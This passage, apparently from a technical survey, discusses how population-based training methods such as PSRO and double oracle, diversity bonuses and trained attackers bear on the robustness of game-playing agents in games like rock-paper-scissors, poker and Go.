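The same thing happens in other games whose equilibrium requires the defender to mix. Every policy in the defender's equilibrium mixture earns the same score against the attacker's equilibrium mixture, because otherwise the defender would drop the worse ones. The defender therefore can't learn how to mix from a frozen population, even one with exactly the right weights. McMahan and colleagues make the same point about their robot. The best route against the adversary's optimal mixture of sensors is easy to find, but it generally isn't an optimal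 plan, since an adversary who knew the route could move the sensors.

The mixture worked for the walking robot because one policy, careful walking, copes with both winds and scores strictly better than the alternatives. With the invented scores, it remains the best response as long as each wind blows at least a quarter of the time, so a frozen population would be enough. Rock-paper-scissors has no single move that copes with every opposing move. Whether a frozen but diverse population can produce a robust policy therefore depends on the task, particularly on whether a single policy can handle every threat without having to be unpredictable.

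If no single policy can do well against every opponent, one option is to let the opponents keep adapting. But the policy and its opponents may then keep reacting to each other without settling, and in fictitious play the average policy converges, not the latest one. Getting a robust policy at the end therefore requires saving versions throughout training and sampling from them, or training a new network to imitate them all.

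The other option is to deploy the mixture itself, drawing a policy at random for each game. McAleer, Lanier and colleagues (2022) note in *Self-Play PSRO* that AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II, produced an equilibrium mixture of its population in this way. The draw has to stay secret, and it has to be repeated because an opponent who plays ten games in a row against the same policy can learn which one it is and exploit it.

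A single network can sometimes represent a mixture. In the sensor problem, any mixture of fixed routes is equivalent to one policy that chooses its direction at random, with suitable probabilities, at each point on the map. The deployed policy must randomize correctly, but training against a frozen population doesn't favor policies that do.

Even for the mixture, the guarantee requires exact best responses. PSRO stops when reinforcement learning fails to find an improvement, which may only mean the training run was too short. Frans Oliehoek and colleagues call such a result a resource-bounded equilibrium, which Bighashdel and colleagues explain as meaning "with these resources, we did not refute that this is an NE" (a Nash equilibrium).

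### How many opponents are enough?

Equilibrium play in rock-paper-scissors needs all three moves, and in a larger game it may need an enormous number. *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2024) begins with a game in which one player writes down k zeros and ones, and the other tries to guess the whole string. At equilibrium the writer has to use all 2^k strings, so double oracle must add all of them. This isn't too worrying, because a good approximation needs far fewer. A writer who chooses evenly among 100 strings will be caught only one time in a hundred.

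The next example is more troubling, because its equilibrium is simple. Two players each pick a whole number from 0 to n − 1. The bigger number wins 1 point, or 2 points if it is bigger by exactly one. The only equilibrium is for both players to pick n − 1. But if both start at 0, the best response is 1, which wins 2 points, whereas every larger number wins only 1. The best response to 1 is then 2, so double oracle climbs one number at a time. Until it reaches the top, every mixture it produces loses by 2 points to the next number up. If the players write their numbers in binary, one digit at a time, a game with only 30 digits has more than a billion numbers to climb through. Starting from random numbers doesn't help much, since the average climb is still proportional to n.

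The 2-point bonus rules out shortcuts. Without it, every larger number is an equally good response, and double oracle is slow only if it always happens to choose the smallest. Zhang and Sandholm's results for simpler kinds of game, including those in which every position can be reached in only one way, also depend on unlucky choices among equally good responses. Zhang and Sandholm add that double oracle tends to converge quickly in practice, within tens or hundreds of rounds even in very large games. The lower bounds therefore don't predict how long a typical game will take, but they mean that nobody can assume in advance that a population of a given size will be enough.

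Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) proved in *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* that no rule for choosing the mixture can avoid the problem in every game if it uses only the saved policies' scores against one another. For any such rule, they can construct a game in which PSRO either never reaches equilibrium or reaches it only after adding every strategy. For example, the game may have 100 strategies and an equilibrium that uses only three of them. A rule with access to all the payoffs would reach an equilibrium within five additions, while the chosen rule would need 99 or fail. This happens because scores among saved policies contain no information about untrained policies.

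Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) offer a more hopeful account in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*. They argue that the games people enjoy are shaped like a spinning top, where height represents a strategy's overall skill and width represents how many strategies form cycles at that level. There are few ways to play almost perfectly and few ways to lose to everyone, but many mediocre styles of play that beat one another in cycles.

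The middle can be extraordinarily wide. In Go, two players could each begin by placing stones on their own half of the board in an order that encodes an identity number. Once both numbers are known, the players consult a table that says who should win, and the other resigns. The table can contain any pattern of wins and losses, including one giant cycle. Half a Go board has room for about 1,000 bits of information, so Go contains a cycle of at least 2^1000 strategies. (Nobody trying to win would play like this, but the example shows how many cycles the rules allow.)

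A population helps a learner get past these cycles. In the simplest version of the theory, strategies fall into layers, and every strategy in a higher layer beats every strategy in a lower one. Suppose the population contains an entire layer, and training finds a new strategy that beats all of its members. The new strategy can't belong to that layer, because it would have to beat itself, and it can't come from a lower layer, because it would lose, so it must come from a higher one. A population that covers only part of the layer doesn't guarantee this, since the new strategy may just be the next step in a cycle. Layers near the top contain few strategies, so a small population is enough there. This may be why it helps to begin by imitating human experts or to give the program a search procedure, since both start the learner above the largest layers.

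To test this, Czarnecki and colleagues collected about 1,000 game-playing programs for each of several games, including tic-tac-toe and Connect Four. They started with a population of the weakest programs and repeatedly replaced its oldest member with the weakest program that could beat the population on average. Small populations cycled, but those above a critical size, which varied between games, reached the strongest programs in almost every experiment. No population size was enough in the artificial "Disc game", which is made up of cycles, and a single opponent was enough in an artificial game where skill alone decides the winner.

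This is good evidence that the number of opponents matters and that the right number depends on the game, but it is weaker evidence about robustness. The programs came mostly from standard search methods with different settings, so they wouldn't include an attacker trained to beat one particular victim. It is also impossible to measure the width of a layer in a large game without searching the whole game. And real games don't divide cleanly into layers, so Czarnecki and colleagues also use a looser grouping. In this grouping, a higher group does at least as well as a lower group overall, but some members of the lower group may still beat some members of the higher one. A policy can be very strong by this standard and still lose to a weak opponent that happens to exploit it.

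### Anytime PSRO and Self-Play PSRO

Training in a large game usually ends long before PSRO reaches equilibrium, so it matters that the mixture can get worse along the way. This can happen in a game with three strategies, A, B and C, in which B beats A by 1 point, C beats B by 2, and A ties with C. These payoffs reproduce the numbers in an example from *Toward Optimal Policy Population Growth in Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (McAleer, Lanier and colleagues, 2024).

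If both players start with only A, the best response is B, and the exploitability is 1. Double oracle adds B. In the restricted game B beats A, so the new equilibrium is always B, which loses to C by 2 points. The population has grown, and the exploitability of its mixture has doubled. (McAleer and colleagues add up the two players' losses instead of averaging them, so their figures are twice as large.)

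The mistake is choosing a mixture as if opponents could use only the strategies already in the population. Anytime double oracle avoids this by limiting the player to its population but letting the opponent use any strategy. When the population contains A and B, the player uses A two thirds of the time and B one third. B and C each gain 2/3 of a point against this mixture, so exploitability falls to 2/3. Exploitability can never rise from one round to the next, because the player can always give a new strategy zero weight and keep the old mixture.

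Finding such a mixture requires computing a best response in the full game for every set of weights considered, which would be far too slow with reinforcement learning. Anytime PSRO instead trains one opponent continuously to beat the current mixture, while the weights shift towards the members that do best against that opponent. When the round ends, the opponent joins the other side's population. This takes the same number of training games as PSRO. If the best responses are exact, exploitability can rise by at most twice the error in solving each restricted game. In practice the best responses are approximate, and in a small version of Battleship the results varied more between runs than with ordinary PSRO.

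Anytime PSRO makes better use of a population, but it may still need just as many policies. In a version of rock-paper-scissors with 50 moves, where the equilibrium uses all of them equally, any method that adds one fixed move at a time has to add all 50. To address this, Self-Play PSRO also adds policies that randomize. Ideally it would add the equilibrium strategy itself, but finding that strategy is the original problem. Instead, it trains an extra policy against the same adapting opponent and adds the average of all the versions that policy went through. As in fictitious play, the hope is that the average will be closer to equilibrium than any single version.

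McAleer and colleagues describe this average as a heuristic and don't prove that it is close to an equilibrium. In their experiments, it lowered exploitability much faster in the early rounds. After five rounds of training on a game that repeats rock-paper-scissors four times, the final mixture gave much more weight to the averaged policies than to the ordinary best responses. Later in training, Self-Play PSRO tended to level off at a higher exploitability than Anytime PSRO, because the weights are harder to learn when one member of the population is still changing. McAleer and colleagues suggest switching from one method to the other partway through, but have no principled rule for when to switch.

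Zhang, Yang and colleagues change how new members are chosen for the population. They define population exploitability as the lowest exploitability of any mixture of the saved policies. Their method, Global PSRO, trains several candidate policies against different mixtures and estimates what the population exploitability would be with each one added. It keeps the candidate with the lowest estimate, along with the opponent it trained to make that estimate. Training the candidates and opponents separately would take a lot of computation, so the candidates share a single network, which takes the mixture each should respond to as an extra input.

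## Does a more diverse population leave fewer weaknesses?

Adding members to a population helps only if they differ in some useful way. The simplest way to create differences is to start each network from different random weights. But this does nothing to keep their behavior different during training, and two networks with different weights may play identically.

Members can also train for different objectives. *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues, 2019) introduced a version of PSRO called rectified Nash response. Each member with positive weight in the equilibrium mixture trains only against members that it beats or ties, so Rock would train against Rock and Scissors but not against Paper, which beats it. Balduzzi and colleagues wanted each member to develop its own strengths, and training Rock against Paper would instead make it more like Scissors,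 which the population already has.

A more direct method is to reward diversity during training. The learner maximizes its score against its opponents plus λ times a measure of diversity, where λ sets how much diversity counts. But a policy can earn this diversity bonus by playing badly in an unusual way. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) describes a bonus for cooperative games that rewards each member of the population for doing well with copies of itself and badly with the other members. To rule out simple sabotage, the method also requires every member to be a best response to some possible partner.

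Finally, a search can keep an archive of distinct behaviours, an approach called quality-diversity search. The best-known method, MAP-Elites, divides possible behaviours into cells and stores the best solution found in each. It repeatedly alters stored solutions and adds a new one to the archive if its cell is empty or it scores higher than the one already there. A mediocre solution can therefore survive if it is the best of its kind. Anne and colleagues list several projects that use such archives to find opponents, including one that searched for football situations in which a trained agent fails. Most of these projects keep the target fixed while they look for ways to beat it.

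### Acting differently and getting different results

All these methods depend on what counts as different. *Unifying Behavioral and Response Diversity for Open-ended Learning in Zero-sum Games* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two kinds of diversity. Policies have behavioural diversity if they act differently, which the paper measures by how often each policy reaches a situation and takes a given action there. Policies have response diversity if they get different results against the same opponents.

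A population can be diverse in its results without being diverse in its behaviour, or the reverse. In a maze, one different turn can decide whether a policy succeeds, so two policies that act almost identically may get very different results. Two chess programs that usually play different openings may have the same record against every opponent in a pool.

Researchers measure response diversity using a table of results with a row for each policy and a column for each opponent. Against Rock, Paper and Scissors in that order, Rock's row is (0, −1, 1) and Paper's is (1, 0, −1). A player who mixes the two equally gets the average, (½, −½, 0). Balduzzi and colleagues use the term "gamescape" for the set of all rows that a population can produce by mixing its policies. Liu and colleagues' response bonus rewards a new policy for the distance between its row and the nearest point in the gamescape.

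One experiment tested the response and behavioural bonuses in a game where each player picks a point on a map with seven evenly spaced hills. A player scores by being close to a hill, but the hills also beat one another in cycles, so a good player has to cover all of them. Ordinary PSRO finished with an exploitability of 0.547. Pipeline PSRO, which trains several best responses in parallel, reached 0.132 without any diversity bonus. It reached 0.138 with the response bonus alone, 0.411 with the behavioural bonus alone, and 0.133 with both.

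Liu and colleagues argue that exploitability is an unfair measure of a population, because it tests only the mixture that PSRO chose. They also estimated how much the best mixture in each population would lose to a strong opponent. The loss was about 0.126 with the behavioural bonus, 0.125 with no bonus and 0.122 with both. So the behavioural bonus had produced a population about as good as the others, but PSRO had picked a bad mixture from it. This is a reasonable defence of the population, but anyone who deploys that mixture is still exposed to its weaknesses. The two bonuses together did better on a table of results among 888 policies for StarCraft II, where they gave the lowest exploitability of the methods tested.

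### Two measures applied to rock-paper-scissors

Balduzzi and colleagues' measure, effective diversity, counts how much the best members of a population beat one another. Let A_ij be the payoff of member i against member j, and let p be an equilibrium mixture of the members. Then

effective diversity = Σ over i and j of p_i × p_j × max(A_ij, 0)

In rock-paper-scissors, each move has probability 1/3, so each ordered pair of moves has weight 1/9. Three of the nine pairs are wins worth 1 point, so the total is 1/3. Balduzzi and colleagues designed the measure to leave out differences that don't affect results, as well as agents that only find new ways to lose.

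Perez Nieves, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Modelling Behavioural Diversity for Learning in Open-Ended Games*, proposed expected cardinality, which despite the paper's title is a measure of response diversity. Write M for the table of payoffs and I for the identity matrix. Then

L = M Mᵀ, and expected cardinality = Tr( I − (L + I)⁻¹ )

Each entry of L compares two rows of the payoff table, and is large when both policies win heavily against the same opponents and lose heavily to the same others. The formula gives the average size of a random subset of the population drawn by a determinantal point process, which rarely selects similar policies together.

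In rock-paper-scissors, L has 2 on the diagonal and −1 everywhere else. The rule weights each subset of moves by the determinant of the matching part of L. The weight is 1 for the empty set, 2 for each single move, and 2 × 2 − (−1) × (−1) = 3 for each pair. The set of all three moves gets 0 because the rows of L add up to zero. The weights total 1 + 6 + 9 = 16, so the weighted average subset size is (6 × 1 + 9 × 2) / 16 = 1.5.

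Adding an exact copy of Rock to both players' populations raises expected cardinality to 5/3, although the copy gives neither player a new strategy. The two Rocks never appear in the same subset, but there are more ways to draw one of them, and the results of Paper and Scissors against Rock count twice. The table compares both measures with population exploitability, which is the exploitability of the best mixture available.

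| Population, the same for both players | Effective diversity | Expected cardinality | Population exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Rock, Paper | 0 | 1 | 1/3 |
| Rock, Paper, Scissors | 1/3 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Rock, Rock, Paper, Scissors | 1/3 | 1.67 | 0 |

Effective diversity handles the copy correctly but doesn't reflect the benefit of adding Paper to Rock. Paper beats Rock, so the equilibrium of the game with only those two moves is to always play Paper, and the measure stays at zero. Yet a player with both moves can play Rock a third of the time and Paper the rest, and lose only 1/3 of a point on average to the best reply.

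Expected cardinality also depends on the scale of the payoffs. If a win counts as ½ and a loss as −½, the value for rock-paper-scissors drops from 1.5 to about 0.86, and if they count as 10 and −10, it rises to almost 2. Anyone who adds expected cardinality to the payoff as a bonus therefore has to choose λ with the scale in mind.

In practice, the diversity bonus often worked. Perez Nieves and colleagues tested it on tables of results from 28 real games, and the resulting populations were never more exploitable than those produced by the PSRO methods they compared it with. In the StarCraft table, exploitability came close to zero with fewer than 50 of the 888 policies. But the only possible attackers in that test were the same 888 policies, and nobody trained a new StarCraft program to beat the resulting mixture.

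### How a search for diversity can miss the best strategy

Perez Nieves and colleagues use a variant of rock-paper-scissors to show how rectified Nash response can fail. The variant adds a fourth move, X, which beats each of the others by only 0.4 points. Suppose the population contains Rock, Paper and Scissors. Rock trains against Rock and Scissors. Against them, playing Rock earns 0 + 1 = 1 in total, while X earns 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8. The same holds for Paper and Scissors, so no member discovers X and the algorithm stops. Ordinary PSRO finds X immediately because it trains against all three moves at once, where X earns 0.4 on average and every other move earns zero.

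Yao, Liu and colleagues (2023) criticize diversity bonuses more generally in *Policy Space Diversity for Non-Transitive Games*. Earlier researchers had justified these bonuses by showing that they enlarge the gamescape. The paper proves that a larger gamescape is neither necessary nor sufficient for lower population exploitability. Its proof uses a game in which one player also has an upgraded version of each move. An upgraded move beats its ordinary version and does at least as well as that version against every other move.

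Suppose the player with the upgrades already has Scissors, upgraded Rock and upgraded Paper, and is considering two additions. The table shows the payoffs.

| Strategy | Against Rock | Against Paper | Against Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scissors | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Upgraded Rock | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Upgraded Paper | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Candidate: upgraded Scissors | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Candidate: half Rock, half upgraded Rock | ½ | −1 | 1 |

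The opponent's population contains only Rock, Paper and an even mixture of them, so the last column is not yet in the data. Without it, upgraded Scissors looks identical to Scissors and adds nothing to the gamescape. The Rock mixture has a new row, so a method that rewards a larger gamescape would score it higher than upgraded Scissors.

That is the wrong choice. With its original three strategies, the player can guarantee an average of 0.20 points against any opponent. Adding upgraded Scissors raises this to 0.33, the most that any strategy in the game can guarantee. Adding the Rock mixture leaves it at 0.20, because the mixture never does better than upgraded Rock. The mixture's row is new only because it does worse against Rock. Yao and colleagues suspect that bonuses of this kind can train a policy to lose, since losing is an easy way to get unusual results.

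### Policy space diversity

Yao and colleagues measure the difference between policies themselves instead of the difference between their results. They call the set of all mixtures of a population its policy hull. A new policy earns a bonus according to its distance from the closest mixture in the hull:

new policy = argmax over π of { u(π, σ) + λ × min over π′ in the hull of dist(π, π′) }

Here u(π, σ) is the policy's average payoff against the opponent's current mixture σ. The distance is the average difference between the action probabilities of π and π′ in the situations that π reaches in play, measured by KL divergence, a standard way to compare probability distributions. Finding the closest mixture exactly would be slow, so the method samples some mixtures and uses the closest of those, which can only overestimate the distance.

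This measure gives no bonus to an exact copy of Rock, because its distance from the hull is zero, but it does give one to Upgraded Scissors, even though the upgrade has not yet made a difference against any opponent.

Yao and colleagues varied λ in their own version of the game with seven hills and in Leduc poker, which uses a six-card deck. The table shows the final exploitability for some of the settings.

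| Game | No bonus | Best λ tested | Largest λ tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven hills | 0.409 | 0.017 (λ = 2) | 0.082 (λ = 50) |
| Leduc poker | 0.590 | 0.356 (λ = 0.5) | 0.664 (λ = 5) |

The improvement in the seven-hills game is very large. In Leduc poker, the best setting of λ cut exploitability by about 40%, but the largest did worse than no bonus. Yao and colleagues have no rule for choosing λ in advance. The bonus takes fairly little computation, about 8% of computing time in Leduc poker, compared with 31% for filling in the payoff table. *Simulation-Free PSRO* (2026) uses a related advantage of measuring diversity by behaviour, which is that the bonus can be calculated without playing every policy against every other, whereas response diversity needs those results.

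Yao and colleagues also tested Goofspiel, a card game in which players make sealed bids for prizes. Their method won 58% of games against ordinary PSRO, 63% against pipeline PSRO and 64% against rectified Nash response. Rectified Nash response won only 39% against ordinary PSRO, although its populations had beaten those of ordinary PSRO in Balduzzi and colleagues' own tests on two games about dividing limited resources. An advantage from one kind of diversity evidently doesn't always carry over to another game. The Goofspiel figures are also head-to-head results, because the eight-card version is too large to compute exploitability exactly. In a five-card version, where they could compute it, Yao and colleagues' method reduced exploitability more than the others did.

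More recent work suggests that distance from the hull is still an imperfect guide. Zhang and colleagues found that, with equal budgets, their own method, Global PSRO, reached lower population exploitability than this one across the games they tested. They then used a diversity bonus to generate more varied candidates, but still chose among them by estimated exploitability. This helped most in Leduc poker, and the gains elsewhere were small or inconsistent. Diversity seems more useful here for generating candidates than for choosing among them.

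### Choosing opponents by tournament

The same question arises in quality-diversity search when choosing which members of an archive to train against. Anne and colleagues studied this with an algorithm that evolves two opposing sides in turn, such as cats and mice controlled by small neural networks. In each generation, the algorithm searches for varied ways to beat 50 frozen opponents and keeps up to 20 solutions for each. From these up to 1,000 solutions, it picks 50 as frozen opponents for the other side.

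The original algorithm picked solutions by behaviour. An image-recognition model converted a picture of each match into a list of numbers, and the algorithm kept the best solution from each group of similar pictures. One problem is that the picture depends on both players, so a cat may seem unusual only because it was chasing an unusual mouse.

Anne and colleagues' main alternative uses a tournament. Every solution plays all 50 of the previous opponents, and the algorithm ranks those opponents by difficulty for that solution. It groups solutions with similar rankings and keeps the one with the best average score in each group. Two cats therefore count as different if they do badly against different mice. Another version, Pareto, treats the score against each opponent as a separate goal and favours solutions that no other solution matches or beats on every goal.

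They ran each version 20 times, with 1.5 million matches per run, and then played the final populations against one another. The table shows the median results for cats. A score above 0.5 means the cat caught the mouse.

| How the algorithm chose opponents | Win rate of the best cat | Best cat's score against the hardest mouse to counter | Mice needed to beat every cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking | 56.7% | 0.81 | 2 |
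| Pareto | 52.6% | 0.60 | 2 |
| Behaviour | 42.0% | 0.47 | 1 |
| Random | 39.5% | 0.48 | 1 |

In the third column, each mouse can face a different cat. With the ranking method, every mouse in the tournament could be caught by at least one cat in the population. With behavioural or random selection, a single mouse could typically escape all 50 cats. Across the three games in the study, choosing by behaviour was not significantly better than choosing at random.

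Coverage, a separate measure of diversity, estimates how many different kinds of challenge a population poses to its opponents. It poorly predicted whether the population could counter those opponents. In a game with two pursuers and two evaders, random selection produced pursuers with slightly higher coverage than the ranking method did (55% versus 52%). But against the evaders that were hardest to counter, the best pursuer from the ranking method scored 0.58, compared with 0.49 for random selection.

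The ranking method did little for the robustness of individual policies. Anne and colleagues took each policy's worst score against any opponent in the tournament and reported the best of these for each population. For cats, it was 0.40 with the ranking method and 0.35 with random selection, so even the most robust cat failed to catch at least one mouse. For mice, it was 0.17 with the ranking method and 0.18 with random selection. The populations had gained better specialists, but a defender would still need to know which one to use against each opponent.

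These findings do not necessarily contradict Yao and colleagues, who argue against judging policies by their results. A picture of one match describes behaviour much more crudely than a policy's action probabilities across many situations. Yao and colleagues also object that results against known opponents can hide differences that matter against unknown ones. A tournament among evolved cats and mice has the same limitation, even if its results are more informative than pictures.

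### Which kinds of diversity have a proven link to exploitability?

Yao and colleagues give the clearest proof, using the policy hull, which is the set of mixtures a population can produce. If one population's hull contains another's, its population exploitability is no higher, because a player can ignore the extra options. Population exploitability is zero exactly when the hull contains an equilibrium.

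But this guarantee is weak. It applies to any added policy, even one chosen at random, and the addition may not help. In the game with upgraded moves, the Rock mixture lies outside the original policy hull, so adding it makes the hull larger, yet the player can still guarantee only 0.20. Yao and colleagues state that each policy their method adds will reduce population exploitability until it reaches zero. But their proof shows only that the hull grows, which means that exploitability won't rise, not that it will fall. They also don't prove that a policy further from the hull will help more than a closer one.

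They do show that if their method can no longer enlarge the hull, the population contains an equilibrium. Ordinary PSRO already has a similar guarantee, so the diversity bonus preserves it but doesn't strengthen it. Both guarantees assume exact optimization. Rectified Nash response has no such guarantee, as the game with the fourth move shows.

For expected cardinality, Perez Nieves and colleagues prove that each new policy enlarges the gamescape, but Yao and colleagues' counterexample shows that a larger gamescape does not guarantee fewer weaknesses. Perez Nieves and colleagues also prove that a version of fictitious play with their bonus converges to equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games, but λ has to shrink to zero during training. The convergence therefore comes from fictitious play, and the proof shows that a fading bonus does not prevent it.

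Effective diversity can even grow while exploitability stays at zero. Balduzzi and colleagues describe several populations that play rock-paper-scissors, each with more decisive wins than the last. An equal mixture of the agents in any one population is unexploitable, but the more decisive populations have higher effective diversity. They value this because those populations win more against a weak opponent, such as one that always plays Rock. That is a good reason to want diversity, but it is unrelated to having fewer weaknesses.

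Random seeds, behavioural archives and tournament rankings are heuristics for reducing exploitability. They may find a missing strategy, and the cat-and-mouse results suggest that rankings do this better than pictures. But no theorem connects a higher score on any of them with lower exploitability. Even the policy-hull result applies only to a population's best mixture. PSRO may fail to choose that mixture, as it did with Liu and colleagues' behavioural bonus.

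## How can robustness be tested after training?

The theorems about populations apply to mixtures of policies and assume exact best responses. They don't guarantee that a single network from a limited training run is robust, so researchers have to test it. Most tests use existing opponents. In more demanding tests, researchers train a new opponent to beat the finished policy.

### Opponents that already exist

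The simplest test is a policy's win rate against the opponents it trained with. A low score means that training failed or that the policy has forgotten something, but a high score may not carry over to other opponents. *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors* (Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues, 2023) measured the gap between familiar and new opponents in games of 1,000 rounds, scoring 1 for each round won and −1 for each round lost. A network trained against 43 hand-written bots beat them by about 220 points on average. A network trained against only 33 of the bots beat the other ten by 120 to 130 points, averaged over 50 different choices of the ten.

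Held-out opponents like those ten are a better test, because the policy can't have memorized how to beat them. But nobody designed them to beat this policy in particular.

Researchers can also swap in opponents from other training runs, which shows whether a policy has only learned the habits of its own training partners. However, runs with similar methods can share a weakness. Tseng and colleagues point out that one kind of attack works on superhuman Go programs from several developers. Those programs could play each other for a long time without exposing the weakness.

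Researchers often summarize such results as a rating. The Elo system, from chess, gives each player one number, and the gap between two players' numbers predicts how often the stronger one wins. Such a rating can't represent a cycle or reflect a weakness that no rated player exploits. *VGC-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for competitive Pokémon battles, shows how large such a weakness can be. Its best agent won all five matches against an intermediate human player and also won matches against someone who had qualified for the world championships. For each of four training set-ups, the researchers also trained a new opponent against the top-rated agent. After 3 million training steps, all four new opponents won about 100% of their games.

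*FightLadder* (2024) used the same test on agents that play the fighting game Street Fighter. In one method, the two sides learn independently. Ding reports that the new opponent's success rate against that method's top-rated agent was 96% on one side of the screen and 91% on the other.

### The repeated rock-paper-scissors benchmark

Lanctot and colleagues took their 43 bots from programming competitions that Darse Billings ran in the early 2000s. Some are deliberately weak, such as one that always plays Rock, while the best are sophisticated. Iocaine Powder, which won the first competition, predicts its opponent's next move in many ways, some of which allow for the opponent second-guessing it. It then uses whichever way would have worked best so far.

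Random play only breaks even. To win more, a player has to exploit patterns in its opponent's moves, which can make its own moves predictable. The benchmark therefore measures both the average return against all 43 bots and the worst average loss to any one of them, then subtracts the second from the first to get the aggregate score.

*Code-Space Response Oracles* (Hennes, Li and colleagues, 2026) added newer methods, including a version of PSRO in which a language model writes each new policy as a program. The table combines results from both papers.

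| Player | Average return | Worst loss to a bot | Aggregate score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenberg, the best bot | 288 | 4 | 285 |
| PopRL, trained against the bots and another learner | 258 | 11 | 247 |
| Language model predicting each move, with no training for the game | 201 | 46 | 155 |
| PSRO with a language model writing programs, best version | 160 | 38 | 122 |
| Random play | 0 | 9 | −9 |
| PSRO with neural networks | −109 | 423 | −532 |
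| Always Rock | −610 | 1,000 | −1,610 |

(Random play's loss of 9 is mostly noise, since taking the worst of 43 measured averages picks out bad luck.)

Ordinary PSRO's final mixture did far worse than random play, so relying on PSRO's guarantee is risky.

PopRL's result is impressive, but its worst loss was measured against the same bots it trained against. Those bots are also imperfect attackers. To measure how much they miss, Lanctot and colleagues trained eight learning agents against each bot separately and kept the highest score. These trained attackers won 420 points per game on average, while the most successful existing bot won 316. Testing with the bots alone therefore missed about a quarter of the losses that trained attackers could cause.

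### Alpha-Kitten

In *ALPHA-KITTEN*, Ananda Kumar (2026) compared opponents from other training runs with outside opponents. The agents play a two-player version of Exploding Kittens, a card game with hidden hands and a lot of luck. The study used five training recipes, with two runs each. In most recipes, the learner faced a mixture of saved copies of itself and fixed opponents, which included earlier agents, a rule-based bot and a player that moved at random.

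Recipe A-plus differed from recipe A only in requiring at least 40% of opponent draws to be fixed opponents. By the end of training, fixed opponents made up almost 60% of A-plus's games. The table compares these two recipes with B-grpo, the strongest recipe in a playoff among the 20 best trained agents.

| Recipe | Wins against two language models | Wins against the random player | Wins against the rule-based bot | Average playoff rank, out of 20 |
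|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-plus | 92.7% | 93.9% | 97.3% | 17.7 |
| A | 85.2% | 89.7% | 95.4% | 14.0 |
| B-grpo | 88.4% | 89.6% | 93.2% | 5.4 |

A-plus ranked first of the five recipes against all four outside opponents, but its three agents finished 16th, 17th and 20th in the playoff. Ananda Kumar suggests that an agent that mostly plays its own copies learns to beat strong opponents similar to itself, while fixed opponents prepare an agent for unfamiliar play. The results fit this explanation, but each recipe used only one random seed, and no experiment varied the 40% setting to test it.

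Of the outside opponents, only the language models were new to A-plus, because the random player and the rule-based bot belonged to its training pool. The language models were also weak, and one of them won exactly half its games against the random player. The experiment is good evidence that playoff rank doesn't predict results against outsiders, but weak evidence that A-plus is robust, since nobody trained an attacker against it.

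Even the ranking of trained agents depended on how Ananda Kumar counted wins. In a tournament of 50 agents, one agent ranked first by games won but eighth by number of opponents beaten, because it won heavily against weak agents and lost to some strong ones. Among the top 20, 15% of trios formed a cycle.

### Training a new attacker

Computing a policy's exact exploitability would show how robust it is, but this can require searching the entire game. Researchers have done this for two-player limit Texas hold'em, a form of poker with about 10^14 decision points. No-limit hold'em has about 10^160 and Go about 10^170, so both are too large for an exact computation.

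In *Approximate Exploitability*, Timbers, Bard and colleagues (2022) replace the exact best response with a learned one. They freeze the victim and train an attacker that combines a neural network with a search through possible moves, much as AlphaZero does. When the search reaches the victim's turn, it uses the victim's policy to predict the reply. In card games, it also uses that policy to infer which hidden cards the victim is likely to hold, based on the victim's actions so far.

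The attacker's winnings are a lower bound on exploitability. If the attacker wins 0.3 points per game more than equilibrium play would, a perfect best response wins at least that much, and perhaps far more. A successful attack therefore proves that a weakness exists, but an attack may fail only because the attacker was weak.

Timbers and colleagues tested their attacker in games where they knew the true exploitability. Against players that moved at random, it found between 90% and 100% of that value. In limit hold'em, the attacker found 90% against a random player, while local best response, an older method designed for poker, found 65%.

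The older method also gave very different results against the same victim, a strong poker program called Slumbot. With 56 bet sizes to choose from, it won 763 thousandths of a big blind (the larger compulsory bet) per hand. When researchers prevented it from betting until the third of the four betting rounds, it won 3,763. Restricting the attacker had raised Slumbot's measured exploitability almost fivefold. The newer attacker won only 1,259 against a reconstruction of Slumbot, so a better general method doesn't always give a tighter bound.

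In Go, Timbers and colleagues attacked two versions of AlphaZero that learned to evaluate positions differently. One version lost more than three quarters of its games against the other but looked less exploitable, because the attacker beat it about 20% of the time and the other about 40%. They then trained the attacker in stages, first against AlphaZero with almost no search and then against progressively deeper search. The attacker's win rate rose to around 90%. The first attack had missed most of the weakness, so it is poor evidence of which version was less exploitable.

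### Three standards of robustness

Weaknesses of similar size can also differ in how hard they are to find. In Leduc poker, a player that always folds has an exploitability of 1. Timbers and colleagues compared it with a rough equilibrium strategy whose exploitability was 1.01, and their attacker needed more training to exploit the equilibrium strategy.

Tseng and colleagues take account of this in three standards that they propose for Go programs and other agents:

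- **Human robustness:** no opponent can make the program commit a game-losing blunder that a human would avoid.
- **Training-compute robustness:** training an attacker that beats the program takes a lot of computation.
- **Inference-compute robustness:** the program can overcome its weaknesses by using more computation while it plays.

None of these criteria requires perfect play, which makes them more practical than zero exploitability. A program can also meet one and fail another. One attacker won 81% of its games against a defended Go program that searched 512 positions per move, but only 4% when the program searched 4,096. More search helped greatly against that attacker, but the attacker exploited blunders that people easily avoid.

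Tseng and colleagues report the computation used for an attack as a share of the computation used to train the victim. This makes it easier to compare attacks on large and small programs, but a small share can still be a lot of computation. This attacker used less than 5%, which was about 1,400 days of work for one graphics processor.

The calculation also has to include the training opponents. In Tseng and colleagues' repeated rounds of attack and defence, training the attackers took 18 times as much computation as training the defender. Suppose a defender takes 100 units of computation to train and its opponents take 1,800, and a new attacker then beats it using 50. The attack used 50% as much computation as training the defender alone, but less than 3% as much as the developer used in total.

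### What a convincing test needs

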